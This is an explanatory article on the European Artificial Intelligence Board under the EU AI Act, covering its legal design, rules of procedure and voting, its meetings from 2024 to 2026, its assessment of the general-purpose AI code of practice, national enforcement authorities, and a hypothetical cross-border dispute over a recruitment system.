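# The European Artificial Intelligence Board under the EU AI Act

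## The Board's members and legal tasks, as settled in 2024

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is an advisory body of the European Union. Its members, one representative from each of the 27 member states, advise the European Commission (the EU's executive) and one another on applying the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The Board cannot fine a company or order one to change a product. It first met on 10 September 2024 and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The Commission's page about the Board lists six documents that the members have endorsed: two assessments of codes of practice (voluntary documents that companies can follow to show they meet certain duties), three papers on technical standards, and a set of answers about medical devices.

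### What the AI Act regulates and who enforces it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, it regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

The Act bans a short list of practices outright, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. Some of them are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, and others serve sensitive purposes, such as hiring. Transparency duties include marking AI-generated content. General-purpose AI models, such as large language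 models, can do many different tasks and go into many products. The Act covers them in a separate chapter, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

These rules start on different dates. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025 and most of the rest since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, set those two dates. Its recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The Board's work on the high-risk rules has therefore been preparatory so far.

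National authorities enforce most of the Act. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on its market comply and can order corrections or withdrawal. It must also name at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems. The exception is general-purpose models, which only the Commission supervises, through its AI Office. Article 3(47), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 65* reproduces, defines any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission, so the Office is not a separate institution in law.

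The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. An example is a chatbot that a laboratory builds on its own language model. The Office also supervises AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for several areas, including AI in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

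### Four designs, 2021 to 2024

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a Board that it would have run itself. Under Article 57 of the proposal, the members were to be the heads of the national supervisory authorities, or officials of similar rank, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy within the EU institutions. The Commission was to chair the meetings, convene them and prepare the agenda, and the Board needed its consent to adopt rules of procedure. The Board could issue non-binding opinions and recommendations. *Proposal for AI Act* (Gross, 2021), a Commission official's slide presentation to national delegates, listed the Commission as the Board's secretariat and gave national authorities the "key role for implementation".

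A presidency draft from the Council of the EU (2022), the institution in which national ministers legislate, replaced the supervisory authorities on the Board with one representative per member state, though the Board would still advise the Commission. The Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022. Article 56 of that text reduced the Data Protection Supervisor to an observer, let the Commission attend without a vote and put a member state's representative in the chair. The Board's role remained advisory, but it would now advise governments as well as the Commission. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*, the Council meant to give the Board greater autonomy. The Council also added a permanent sub-group for stakeholders and gave the Board a say in preparing implementing and delegated acts, the detailed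 rules that the Commission adopts under a law.

Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, instead proposed replacing the Board with an AI Office that had its own legal personality, funding and staff. PYMNTS's *MEPs push for new office to enforce the EU's AI rulebook* described it as "a little short of a new EU agency". Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The office would have been an independent body in Brussels. Its management board would have included the member states, the Commission, the Data Protection Supervisor and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity (Mondaq, *European Parliament adopts negotiating mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). Under Articles 57a and 57b of Parliament's text, only the national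 representatives would have voted, and they would have elected the chair from among themselves.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Parliament's office would have monitored compliance, coordinated joint investigations and issued guidance. This was much more than the Council wanted. The office would still not have been a central regulator, since national authorities would have kept the power to impose penalties. The main difference was independence, because an office with its own staff and budget could have pressed a reluctant government or the Commission without relying on either for its secretariat.

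The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to the European Sources Online chronology. The compromise gave Parliament's name, "AI Office", to a part of the Commission, which formally created the Office on 24 January 2024. It left the Board almost exactly as the Council had proposed, with member states as the only voting members, one of them as chair, and no binding powers. It also kept Parliament's idea of an advisory forum for industry, civil society and academia, as a separate body in place of the Council's stakeholder sub-group.

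### Article 65: members, observers and chair

Each member state designates one representative for a three-year term, which it can renew once. Recital 149, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 65 AI Act* prints beside the article, allows the representative to be any person from a public entity who has the competences and powers to coordinate at national level. A ministry official can therefore qualify as easily as the head of a supervisory authority, which was not the case under the 2021 proposal. The government must give its representative the authority to promote consistency among its national authorities and to collect data from them. The representative is also the country's single contact point for the Board.

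Only these 27 people vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor takes part as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The Board can invite other authorities and experts when an item concerns them. In practice, the observers also include countries that the article doesn't mention. The European Free Trade Association countries in the European Economic Area (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) take part, and Moldova gained observer status in June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda*.

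One of the national representatives chairs the Board. The members adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, or 18 of 27. These rules set out how the members select the chair, how long the chair serves, and how voting works. The members must also set up two standing sub-groups, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities, and may create others.

The Commission gave up the chair it had proposed for itself in 2021 but kept the preparatory work. Its AI Office provides the secretariat, convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. With the Board meeting for a day every few months, this work gives the Commission considerable influence over what members discuss and which papers they see. The article requires the Board to operate in a way that safeguards its objectivity and impartiality, without specifying how.

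### Article 66: the tasks

Article 66 requires the Board to "advise and assist the Commission and the Member States" so that they apply the Act consistently and effectively. It then lists fifteen specific tasks that the Board "may in particular" carry out, so the Board can choose among them and the list is not exhaustive. The table below groups these tasks, using the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66*. The grouping has no legal force, and some tasks could fit in more than one row.

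| Group | Points | What the Board may do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | (a), (d), (g), (h), (k) | Help national authorities coordinate and support their joint activities; bring administrative practices closer together; promote a shared reading of the Act's concepts; cooperate with other EU bodies; help regulatory sandboxes share information |
| Advice and opinions | (c), (e), (l), (n), (o) | Advise on implementation, especially for general-purpose models; issue recommendations and written opinions; contribute to guidance; give the Commission opinions on "qualified alerts" and receive those of member states |
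| Shared expertise | (b), (f), (j) | Collect and share technical knowledge and good practice; support AI literacy and public awareness; help assess the training needs of national staff |
| International work | (i), (m) | Contribute to cooperation with non-EU authorities and international organisations; advise the Commission on international AI matters |

(A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies test AI before selling it. A qualified alert is a warning about a general-purpose model from the Scientific Panel, the Act's group of independent experts.)

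Point (e) is the widest. It lets the Board issue opinions on its own initiative on any matter relevant to the Act's implementation. The examples include codes of practice, Commission guidelines, technical standards, draft delegated acts, and possible changes to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and to the prohibited practices in Article 5. If a majority of governments came to think that the EU should ban some new use of AI, the Board would be a natural place to record that view, although only Parliament and the Council could change the prohibitions.

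Under point (a), the Board may support joint activities of market surveillance authorities, such as joint investigations, but only with the agreement of the authorities concerned. The independent office Parliament proposed would have coordinated such investigations itself.

The Digital Omnibus left both articles alone. The text of European Commission's *Article 65*, consolidated at 27 July 2026, carries no mark of amendment, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows none in Article 66 either. The amendments that matter to the Board are in other articles:

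- **AI literacy (Article 4).** The Board "shall adopt recommendations", including common objectives, to help the Commission and member states promote AI literacy. This is a duty, where Article 66 offers only options.
- **Codes of practice for general-purpose models (Article 56).** The AI Office and the Board used to assess jointly whether a code covered the duties it was meant to cover. The Commission now makes that assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board".
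- **Codes of practice on AI-generated content (Article 50).** The Commission assesses these too, with the same regard for the Board's opinion.
- **Guidance for providers (Articles 72 and 96).** The Commission must take utmost account of the Board's opinion in its guidance on how providers monitor high-risk systems after sale, due by 2 September 2027. It must also involve the Board in its general guidelines on the Act.

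On balance the Board probably lost a little influence. The Commission now has to consult it on more subjects, but can depart from its opinions even after taking utmost account of them. The Board also lost its part in the joint assessment of codes, which was the only formal judgement it shared in making. The change to Article 72 has a similar effect on governments. The old text required an implementing act, on which a separate committee of member states would have voted. Governments now give an opinion through the Board instead.

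### What "advise and assist" leaves out

The Board cannot investigate a company, demand documents from one, impose a fine or take a product off the market. Those powers belong to the market surveillance authorities and, within its own areas, to the AI Office. Since July 2026, the AI Office can also inspect the premises of AI system providers and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. The Board also cannot give orders to a national authority. If one country's authority objects to a measure that another has taken against an AI system, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the measure was justified.

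Other institutions have some formal duties to the Board. The AI Office must supply standard templates when the Board asks for them. The Commission must send the Board the reports in which governments assess the staff and funding of their AI authorities. The Board can respond with recommendations, for example that an authority hire more engineers, but it cannot make governments follow them.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with binding decisions. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out that this power became critical in handling contested decisions by the Irish regulator, which supervises many large technology companies because they have their headquarters in Ireland. The AI Act gives its Board no similar power, and Novelli and colleagues argue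 that a government with an idiosyncratic reading of the law could therefore hinder its uniform application. Their most serious example is remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places, in a country where democracy is eroding.

The concern about Ireland has since weakened. The Commission supervised general-purpose models from the start, and the Digital Omnibus has now put many of the large companies' AI systems under its supervision too, so national regulators will handle fewer of the cases most likely to set one of them against the others. The concern about biometrics remains, because a police force that uses a facial recognition system is generally still supervised by its own country's authorities. If those authorities fail to act, the Board can issue an opinion, but any remedy has to come from the Commission or the courts.

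These advisory tasks had no legal effect until 2 August 2025, when the Act's chapter on governance, which contains Articles 65 and 66, began to apply. By then the Board had been meeting for almost eleven months and had held four official meetings.

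## The first four meetings and the first formal assessment, September 2024 to August 2025

National officials began to organise the Board before it legally existed. On 19 June 2024, six weeks before the AI Act entered into force, they held a preparatory meeting at a Commission building in Brussels. They compared their plans for supervising AI and discussed how the Board should select a chair, take decisions and form sub-groups, according to *Commission Hosts High-Level Meeting to Propel EU's AI Act Implementation*. Akin's *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board* reports that all the member states sent delegates. Roberto Viola, who heads the Commission's digital department, attended with Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office.

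The Board's rules of procedure would settle most of these questions, so governments could use the drafting to limit the Commission's role. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries make significant changes to AI Board’s procedures, structure*, reported from internal documents that by early September government representatives had "significantly amended" the draft to try to reduce the Commission's influence.

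The members adopted the rules at their first official meeting, on 10 September 2024. The rest of the agenda covered the promotion of generative AI in Europe, international work, the Commission's first documents for implementing the Act, and national plans for supervision, according to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI* (2024). The AI Office was still hiring at the time, and had recruited 25 technical experts and planned to employ 140 people in all, according to Kroet's *Commission brings medical, toys rules in line with AI Act* (2024).

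Few of the delegates were regulators. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) shows that most governments sent officials from economy or digital ministries, or from agencies that run digital public services. Only Spain sent an agency for AI supervision. Italy and Cyprus sent cybersecurity authorities, and one of Austria's two delegations came from the University of Graz. No national data protection authority attended. The shortage of regulators was partly a matter of timing, because governments still had almost a year to name their AI authorities, but it also meant that officials whose job is often to promote technology companies wrote the Board's rules.

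### The 2024 rules of procedure

Under the rules that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted, a proposed opinion or recommendation passes through several steps.

The AI Office, in consultation with the chair, convenes meetings and drafts their agendas. It must give 30 days' notice of a meeting in person. The Board has to meet at least twice a year, and the Office must also call a meeting if the chair or a majority of members ask for one. Any member can suggest an agenda item. If at least three states make a reasoned request for an item, the Office "should" add it. Most of the other rules use the stronger "shall", so the Office could arguably refuse. But members can change the agenda when they adopt it at the start of the meeting, so the Office cannot keep a subject off the agenda if they insist on it.

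The Office sends the papers at least seven days before the meeting, or three in urgent cases if the chair agrees. This leaves little time for a ministry that has to consult other ministries and its regulators before taking a position.

At the meeting, the members try to reach a consensus. If no member objects, the chair can declare a text adopted without a vote. Any member can demand a formal vote, in which each state has one vote and the text needs a simple majority of the Board's members. That is 14 of the 27, however many attend, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

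The Board can also decide in writing if the chair and the AI Office propose it. If they invite comments first, they must allow at least 14 days. The Office then sends out the text for a vote, with a deadline of at least five working days. The threshold is still 14 states, but a state that doesn't reply by the deadline counts as agreeing.

Suppose that five states support a text, nine oppose it and 13 don't respond:

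| | Formal vote in a meeting | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 5 | 5 |
| Against | 9 | 9 |
| No response | 13, not counted | 13, counted as agreement |
| Total in favour | 5 | 18 |
| Needed | 14 | 14 |
| Result | Not adopted | Adopted |

A text needs 14 votes to pass in a meeting. In a written vote, silence counts as agreement, so opponents need 14 votes to block it. The nine opponents in the example could ask to move the text to a meeting, but that also takes 14 members, so they would need five more governments to join them. The rules don't cover a state that replies only to abstain, though its abstention presumably doesn't count as agreement, since it has replied.

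Small administrations may not have an official free to answer every consultation, so counting silence this way keeps uncontroversial texts from failing because too few ministries replied. But it also means a text can go out in the Board's name with the active support of only a few governments. The choice of procedure, which the chair and the AI Office make initially, can also decide the outcome.

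The AI Office has a larger role in the sub-groups, where most of the detailed work takes place. It chairs all of them, though the members of a sub-group may elect a co-chair from among themselves. It also provides the secretariat and proposes each sub-group's terms of reference, which the Board adopts. The Office drafts the Board's minutes under the chair's responsibility and publishes them, with redactions where confidentiality requires.

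If governments wanted to reduce the Commission's influence, they succeeded only in part. They can force items onto the agenda and call meetings, and only they vote. But the Commission's staff write most of the papers and run the groups that discuss them, and a government that wants a different text has to find time and experts to write one. Changing the rules takes the same two-thirds majority as adopting them. The rules require a review after two years, or sooner if a majority of members ask for one, but members set up a sub-group to review them after six months.

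### The meetings of December 2024 and March 2025

Hungary chaired the second meeting, on 10 December 2024, under a rotation that followed the presidency of the Council until the end of 2025. Presentations took up much of the day. According to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the AI Board* (2024), Austria and Norway spoke about AI literacy, and Malta, Finland and Slovenia about their plans for national supervision. The independent experts leading the work on the code of practice for general-purpose models reported on their progress. Members also adopted terms of reference for sub-groups and discussed the Commission's upcoming guidelines on prohibited practices and on what counts as an "AI system".

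The third meeting took place on 24 March 2025. Dariusz Standerski, a state secretary in Poland's digital ministry, chaired it, according to the Irish-language version of the European Commission's notice, *An tríú cruinniú den Bhord um an Intleacht Shaorga tagtha le chéile*. The Commission's minutes, *AI Board meeting* (2025), list 26 of the 27 member states as present, all except Romania.

The meeting opened with a Commission survey of how governments planned to organise national supervision. Their answers were still tentative, a little over four months before the deadline for naming authorities. Members reported a shortage of resources and difficulty finding technical experts. Several stressed that companies could not apply the Act properly without harmonised standards, the technical specifications that turn its requirements into engineering practice. Several also asked for guidance on notifying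 authorities and the certification bodies they oversee. Members also wanted a more coordinated approach to penalties. The AI Office agreed to circulate a summary of the survey and to work on guidance on both subjects.

Several members also wanted the Commission to consult governments more and to give them longer to respond. The dates suggest they had a point. The third draft of the code of practice came out on 11 March and consultation on it closed on 30 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The AI Office scheduled a technical briefing on the draft for Board members on 3 April, four days after the consultation closed. It scheduled another for 28 April, on the guidelines about prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system, almost three months after the prohibitions began to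 apply. The complaint was only about time, and members welcomed the changes in the third draft.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, presented the AI Continent Action Plan, a set of measures to promote AI in Europe that the Commission was about to adopt. The AI Office's safety team briefed members on recent technical developments, and they showed a "keen interest" in working more closely with the team. Members agreed by consensus on joint measures to explain the Act to the public and help companies comply, and each government would nominate a contact point for this work.

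The secretariats of two European Parliament committees, internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), had asked to become observers on the Board. These committees had led Parliament's work on the AI Act. After questions and comments, the Board decided to "further analyse" the request. At the same meeting, it admitted the European Forum for Innovation Facilitators, a network of financial supervisors, as an observer to the sub-group on regulatory sandboxes. The minutes record no reason for the different treatment. The forum had asked to join only one sub-group, whereas the committee staff would have observed the whole Board's discussions, including those about the Commission's drafts.

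The minutes don't name the governments that raised complaints or had doubts about Parliament's request. One member made suggestions about the level of detail in the minutes, and the Board agreed that any member who wanted its position recorded should say so when speaking. A government can therefore keep its views out of the minutes by not asking for them to be included. This may encourage franker discussion, but it makes it hard for a national parliament to check what its own government said.

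### Sub-groups and the guidance on medical devices

At the September 2024 meeting, members agreed to create the sub-groups in phases. By March 2025, the sub-groups in the first two phases had all been set up and were meeting regularly, and the Board adopted the terms of reference for the second phase that month. According to the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), the sub-groups for market surveillance and notifying authorities were to follow in a third phase, in the second half of 2025.

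Governments can send their Board representatives or specialists to the sub-groups. A steering group on general-purpose AI tracked the code of practice. Another sub-group dealt with regulatory sandboxes. A sub-group on AI innovation considered matters outside the Act. In June 2025, for example, it discussed an OECD report on the progress of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI.

The sub-group on standards wrote the three papers on technical standards that the Board has endorsed. One, according to the European Commission, is a public guide to the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. Another tracks the work of international standards bodies. The third reports on an internal survey about which further standards the Act needs. Each national delegation consulted authorities, industry and researchers at home, then submitted a single response. The survey is an example of what the Board can do better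 than the Commission alone, since the Commission would otherwise have had to gather these views country by country.

Another sub-group worked on medical devices. Software that detects tumours in scans, for example, can fall under both the AI Act and the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and an AI system that analyses blood samples can fall under both the AI Act and the separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics. Manufacturers wanted to know how the AI Act's requirements fit with those of the medical regulations. In September 2024 the Commission told governments that it was preparing to revise technical aspects of both medical regulations to align them with the AI Act, according to a meeting document reported by Kroet. Certification rules for radio equipment, and rules for toys and machinery, would also need adapting.

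Such a revision takes time, so the sub-group wrote guidance on the laws as they stood. It worked with the new technologies group of the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national medical device authorities work together. The Board's rules of procedure allow such joint work with other Commission expert groups. The guidance answers the most common questions about how the laws interact. The European Commission calls it an initial set of answers, to be updated and expanded regularly.

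The guidance can't change either law, and courts don't have to follow it. It is useful because two groups of officials who might have given manufacturers different answers have agreed on the same ones. A company that sells a device across the EU will probably find it more useful than an opinion from the Board alone, because the authorities that already regulate its product helped write the guidance.

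### The June 2025 meeting and the calls for a pause

By the fourth meeting, on 30 June 2025, some governments were questioning whether parts of the Act should apply on schedule. Poland was promoting a "stop the clock" proposal to delay some of the rules. Standerski, who had chaired the Board in March, was the proposal's main advocate. MLex, a regulatory news service, expected the Board to discuss it at the June meeting, after talks at a digital summit in Gdańsk and in the Council. Standerski presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make the EU's digital laws more coherent, and said that applying the Act in 27 different ways would be the "worst-case scenario". Poland also wanted regulators from several countries to run sandboxes together.

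The meeting didn't settle the matter. Four days later, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board* that a decision could come at the Board's next meeting, then expected on 18 September. By then Czechia, Denmark and Germany were among the governments calling for a pause, along with large companies such as Mistral, ASML and Airbus. The Board did not meet again until 24 October. It could not change the Act's dates, which governments and Parliament eventually changed through the Digital Omnibus. The Board was still a useful place for governments that wanted a delay to find out how many others agreed.

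The AI Office also planned to consult the Board in June on the code of practice and on a template for companies to summarise their training data, according to STM's *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*. The code was running late. It had been due in May, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes, and the duties it was supposed to help companies meet would apply from 2 August.

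### The adequacy assessment of 1 August 2025

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The code's twelve commitments fall into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Before companies could use the code with any confidence, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether it covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publish their assessment, under Article 56 as it then stood (SpringLex, 2024). Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models and covers matters such as technical documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents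 and protect the model from attack.

The assessors therefore compare the code with the law, looking for commitments in the code that would fulfil each legal duty. They don't examine whether any company keeps those commitments, and they can't yet know how well the commitments will work in practice.

On 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply, the Commission and the Board confirmed in separate documents that the code was an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the Commission's opinion matches the code in some detail to the Act's requirements for documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. On the testing of models with systemic risk, it cites methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously, and the code's requirement that others be able to reproduce the evaluations. The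 Commission concluded that the code meets the requirements of Article 56 and noted that the Board would issue its own assessment. It added that the code remains subject to monitoring and possible changes.

The Board's assessment reached the same conclusion as the AI Office's. The European Commission reports both in a single sentence and mentions no conditions or dissent from the Board. The Board's agreement was more informative than the AI Office's approval, which was never much in doubt because the Office had organised the drafting of the code and would later supervise the companies that signed it. The Board's members had not run the process, and some had complained about it in March.

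It is harder to judge how closely governments examined the code. The Board held no official meeting between 30 June, before the final text existed, and 24 October. Its rules allow it to adopt a document outside a meeting only by written procedure, in which silence counts as agreement, so it almost certainly used that procedure. The timing fits, because 14 days for comments from 10 July, followed by five working days for a vote, would have ended on 31 July. If so, governments had the shortest period the rules allow for a procedure with a comment stage, and some of the 27 may have agreed by not replying. They had seen earlier drafts, though, and few would have wanted the duties to start without an approved code.

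Parliament had no part in the decision. With observer status on the Board, staff of Parliament's committees could have followed its discussions of the earlier drafts, though the committees would not have had a vote.

The assessment has limited legal effect. The code remains voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. Harmonised standards carry more weight because a company that follows them has a presumption of conformity, which means a regulator must treat it as compliant unless there is evidence to the contrary.

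Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" within the EU, a stronger form of approval, by adopting an implementing act. The assessment of 1 August did not involve such an act.

Companies that signed the code of practice gained mostly practical benefits. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission promised them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that chose another route. The AI Office can still investigate a company that has signed, and can find that it broke the law. But the Office has declared that the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so it would be awkward for it to argue that a company had kept every commitment and still fallen short. Companies had more time to decide whether to sign for models already on the market, because the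 Act gave those models another two years to comply.

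## Coordinating the national authorities, August 2025 to July 2026

Member states had until 2 August 2025, the day the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority each. Each also had to choose a market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, other member states and the EU institutions. Most missed the deadline, so the Board had to start coordinating national authorities while many countries still had none in place.

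### Naming the authorities

The authorities must act independently and impartially. They also need enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Article 70*. The single point of contact is a separate role from the national representative on the Board, though one agency can fill both. Germany's contact point, for example, collects information from the country's other authorities and deals with the AI Office and the Board, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*.

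By mid-September 2025 the Commission had published the contact points of only seven countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. Kroet (2025) reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* that the Commission had not yet published a list of the authorities themselves. By April 2026 the Commission's official list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, covered the same seven countries and Italy. Three of the eight entries were still awaiting a final national decision.

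The official list understated progress because it left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which had all chosen their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website about the Act, counted nine countries that had named both kinds of authority as of 17 June 2026. Another 12 had drafted a law, made an announcement or named one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which probably brought the total to ten, almost a year after the deadline. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against governments that fail to name an authority.

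The countries that have chosen their authorities organise supervision very differently. Cyprus gave all the roles to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the workplace safety regulator, so that companies deal with regulators who already know their industry. A national AI Office is to coordinate them. The bill to implement the Act was still before the Irish senate in early July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026). The government appointed the office's chairwoman and board in August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

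Germany chose a mixed model in which financial and media regulators supervise AI in their own fields, and the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, covers sectors that had no product regulator before. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says it also runs a centre that helps the other authorities with complex decisions.

These choices affect the Board's work, because a Cypriot official can answer a question about national practice after asking one authority, while an Irish official may have to ask 15. The Irish arrangement probably produces better-informed answers about banks or medical devices, but Ireland has to settle differences among its own regulators before it can help settle differences across the EU.

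Governments' first reports on their authorities' staff and money were also due by 2 August 2025, with further reports due every two years. The Board can respond with recommendations. Members had complained of shortages in March 2025, but none of the six documents the Board has endorsed deals with the subject.

### The two standing sub-groups

In a letter of 28 July 2025, the European Commission asked each government to nominate one technical official and a substitute to each of the sub-groups for market surveillance and notifying authorities by 15 September. It advised governments that had not finished choosing their authorities to nominate people provisionally from the bodies they expected to choose. It said it would schedule the first meetings for early autumn. The officials in the market surveillance group come from each country's single point of contact, so only one of Ireland's 15 authorities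 has a seat.

The market surveillance group also serves as the administrative cooperation group (ADCO) for the AI Act. EU product law already had such groups, where national inspectors of toys, lifts and other products work together. The general law behind these groups, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, also provides many of the inspection powers used under the AI Act. Using the Board's sub-group as the ADCO avoids creating a second body with the same members.

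Under that regulation, an ADCO can organise joint projects, including inspections in several countries at once. It can also develop common methods, compare test results and suggest a shared approach to a problem. It can't decide a case, which remains the job of the national authority that opened it.

The regulation sets the group's tasks as an ADCO, so it doesn't depend on the Board for them. Most Board members also can't attend its meetings because, as the Commission reminded governments, ADCO meetings are only for market surveillance authorities and the Commission. A ministry official who sits on the Board can attend only if the ministry is itself such an authority. This separates inspectors somewhat from officials whose job is to promote the technology industry, though less so in Hungary, where the market surveillance authority is the minister for enterprise development. The group is still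 not independent of the Commission, whose AI Office chairs all the Board's sub-groups.

The Commission's page about the Board documents no meeting, joint inspection or recommendation by either group. The groups may well have met, since the page gives dates only for meetings of the full Board. But they had little to inspect together. The high-risk rules did not apply yet, most countries had not finished naming their authorities, and the Act's procedure for disputes between authorities began to apply only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 81*.

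### A disputed recruitment system

To illustrate that procedure, suppose that in January 2028 a Lithuanian company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. The duties for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027, but a program already on sale by then would be exempt unless the company later changed its design significantly. The company built its program on another firm's language model, so national authorities supervise the program.

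In February the Bundesnetzagentur receives complaints that the program gives low scores to people who have taken parental leave. It has good reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, so it must check the program against all the Act's requirements and cooperate with the German bodies that protect those rights. On 1 March it concludes that the company did not test its data properly for bias, and orders a correction.

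The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the company at most 15 working days to comply, so the deadline is 22 March. Employers in other countries use the program too, so the Bundesnetzagentur also informs the Commission and the other member states. The company must correct the program everywhere in the EU that it has sold it.

The correction is inadequate. On 3 April the Bundesnetzagentur provisionally bans the program in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other states, giving its reasons and the company's arguments. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban is legally considered justified, and every other authority must restrict the program in its own country without undue delay. Silence also counts as agreement in the Board's written votes, but the consequences for the company are far greater here.

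On 20 June the Lithuanian authority objects because it considers the company's tests adequate. The Commission must now consult the national authority and the company, and decide whether the ban is justified. Under Article 81 of the AI Act, it has until 3 October, six months after the German notification, regardless of when the objection arrives.

If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states, including Lithuania, must take appropriate measures against the program. If it rejects the ban, Germany must lift it. If the Commission finds that the ban is justified but that the fault lies in a harmonised standard the company followed, it must also start the EU's procedure for challenging that standard.

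The limits are shorter when an authority finds that a system breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions:

| Step | High-risk system | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects or withdraws the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
| The Commission decides a dispute | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

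A company can also claim that its program is not high-risk, since the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk. The authority first checks this claim under Article 80. If it finds the program high-risk and the company still doesn't comply, the dispute follows the same route to the Commission.

The Board has no part in the decision. Articles 79 and 81 don't require anyone to notify it, consult it or wait for its opinion. It can be more useful before a dispute begins. Through the ADCO, the German and Lithuanian authorities could have agreed in advance how to test recruitment systems for bias, or investigated the program together. The Commission must also consult the Board on its guidelines about which systems are high-risk, and it published a draft of them for comment in May 2026. Once the case is under way, the Board could issue an opinion on its own initiative about how to test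 such systems, but the Commission could ignore it.

### The contrast with data protection

The European Data Protection Board, whose members include the heads of the national data protection authorities, can itself settle disputes between those authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads a cross-border case and drafts the decision. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects a relevant and reasoned objection, the board decides the matter by a two-thirds majority, normally within a month, and the lead authority must follow its decision. In 2023 the board required the Irish regulator to fine Meta over transfers of personal data to the United States, and the regulator imposed a fine of €1.2 billion.

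The AI Act gives this final decision to the Commission because it follows EU product law, under which the Commission has long ruled on national bans. The drawback is that the Commission is a political body that also wants Europe to adopt AI quickly, whereas data protection regulators are independent of governments and of the Commission. A joint ruling by national AI authorities would have been easier to present as impartial, though many of those authorities did not exist when the Act was designed.

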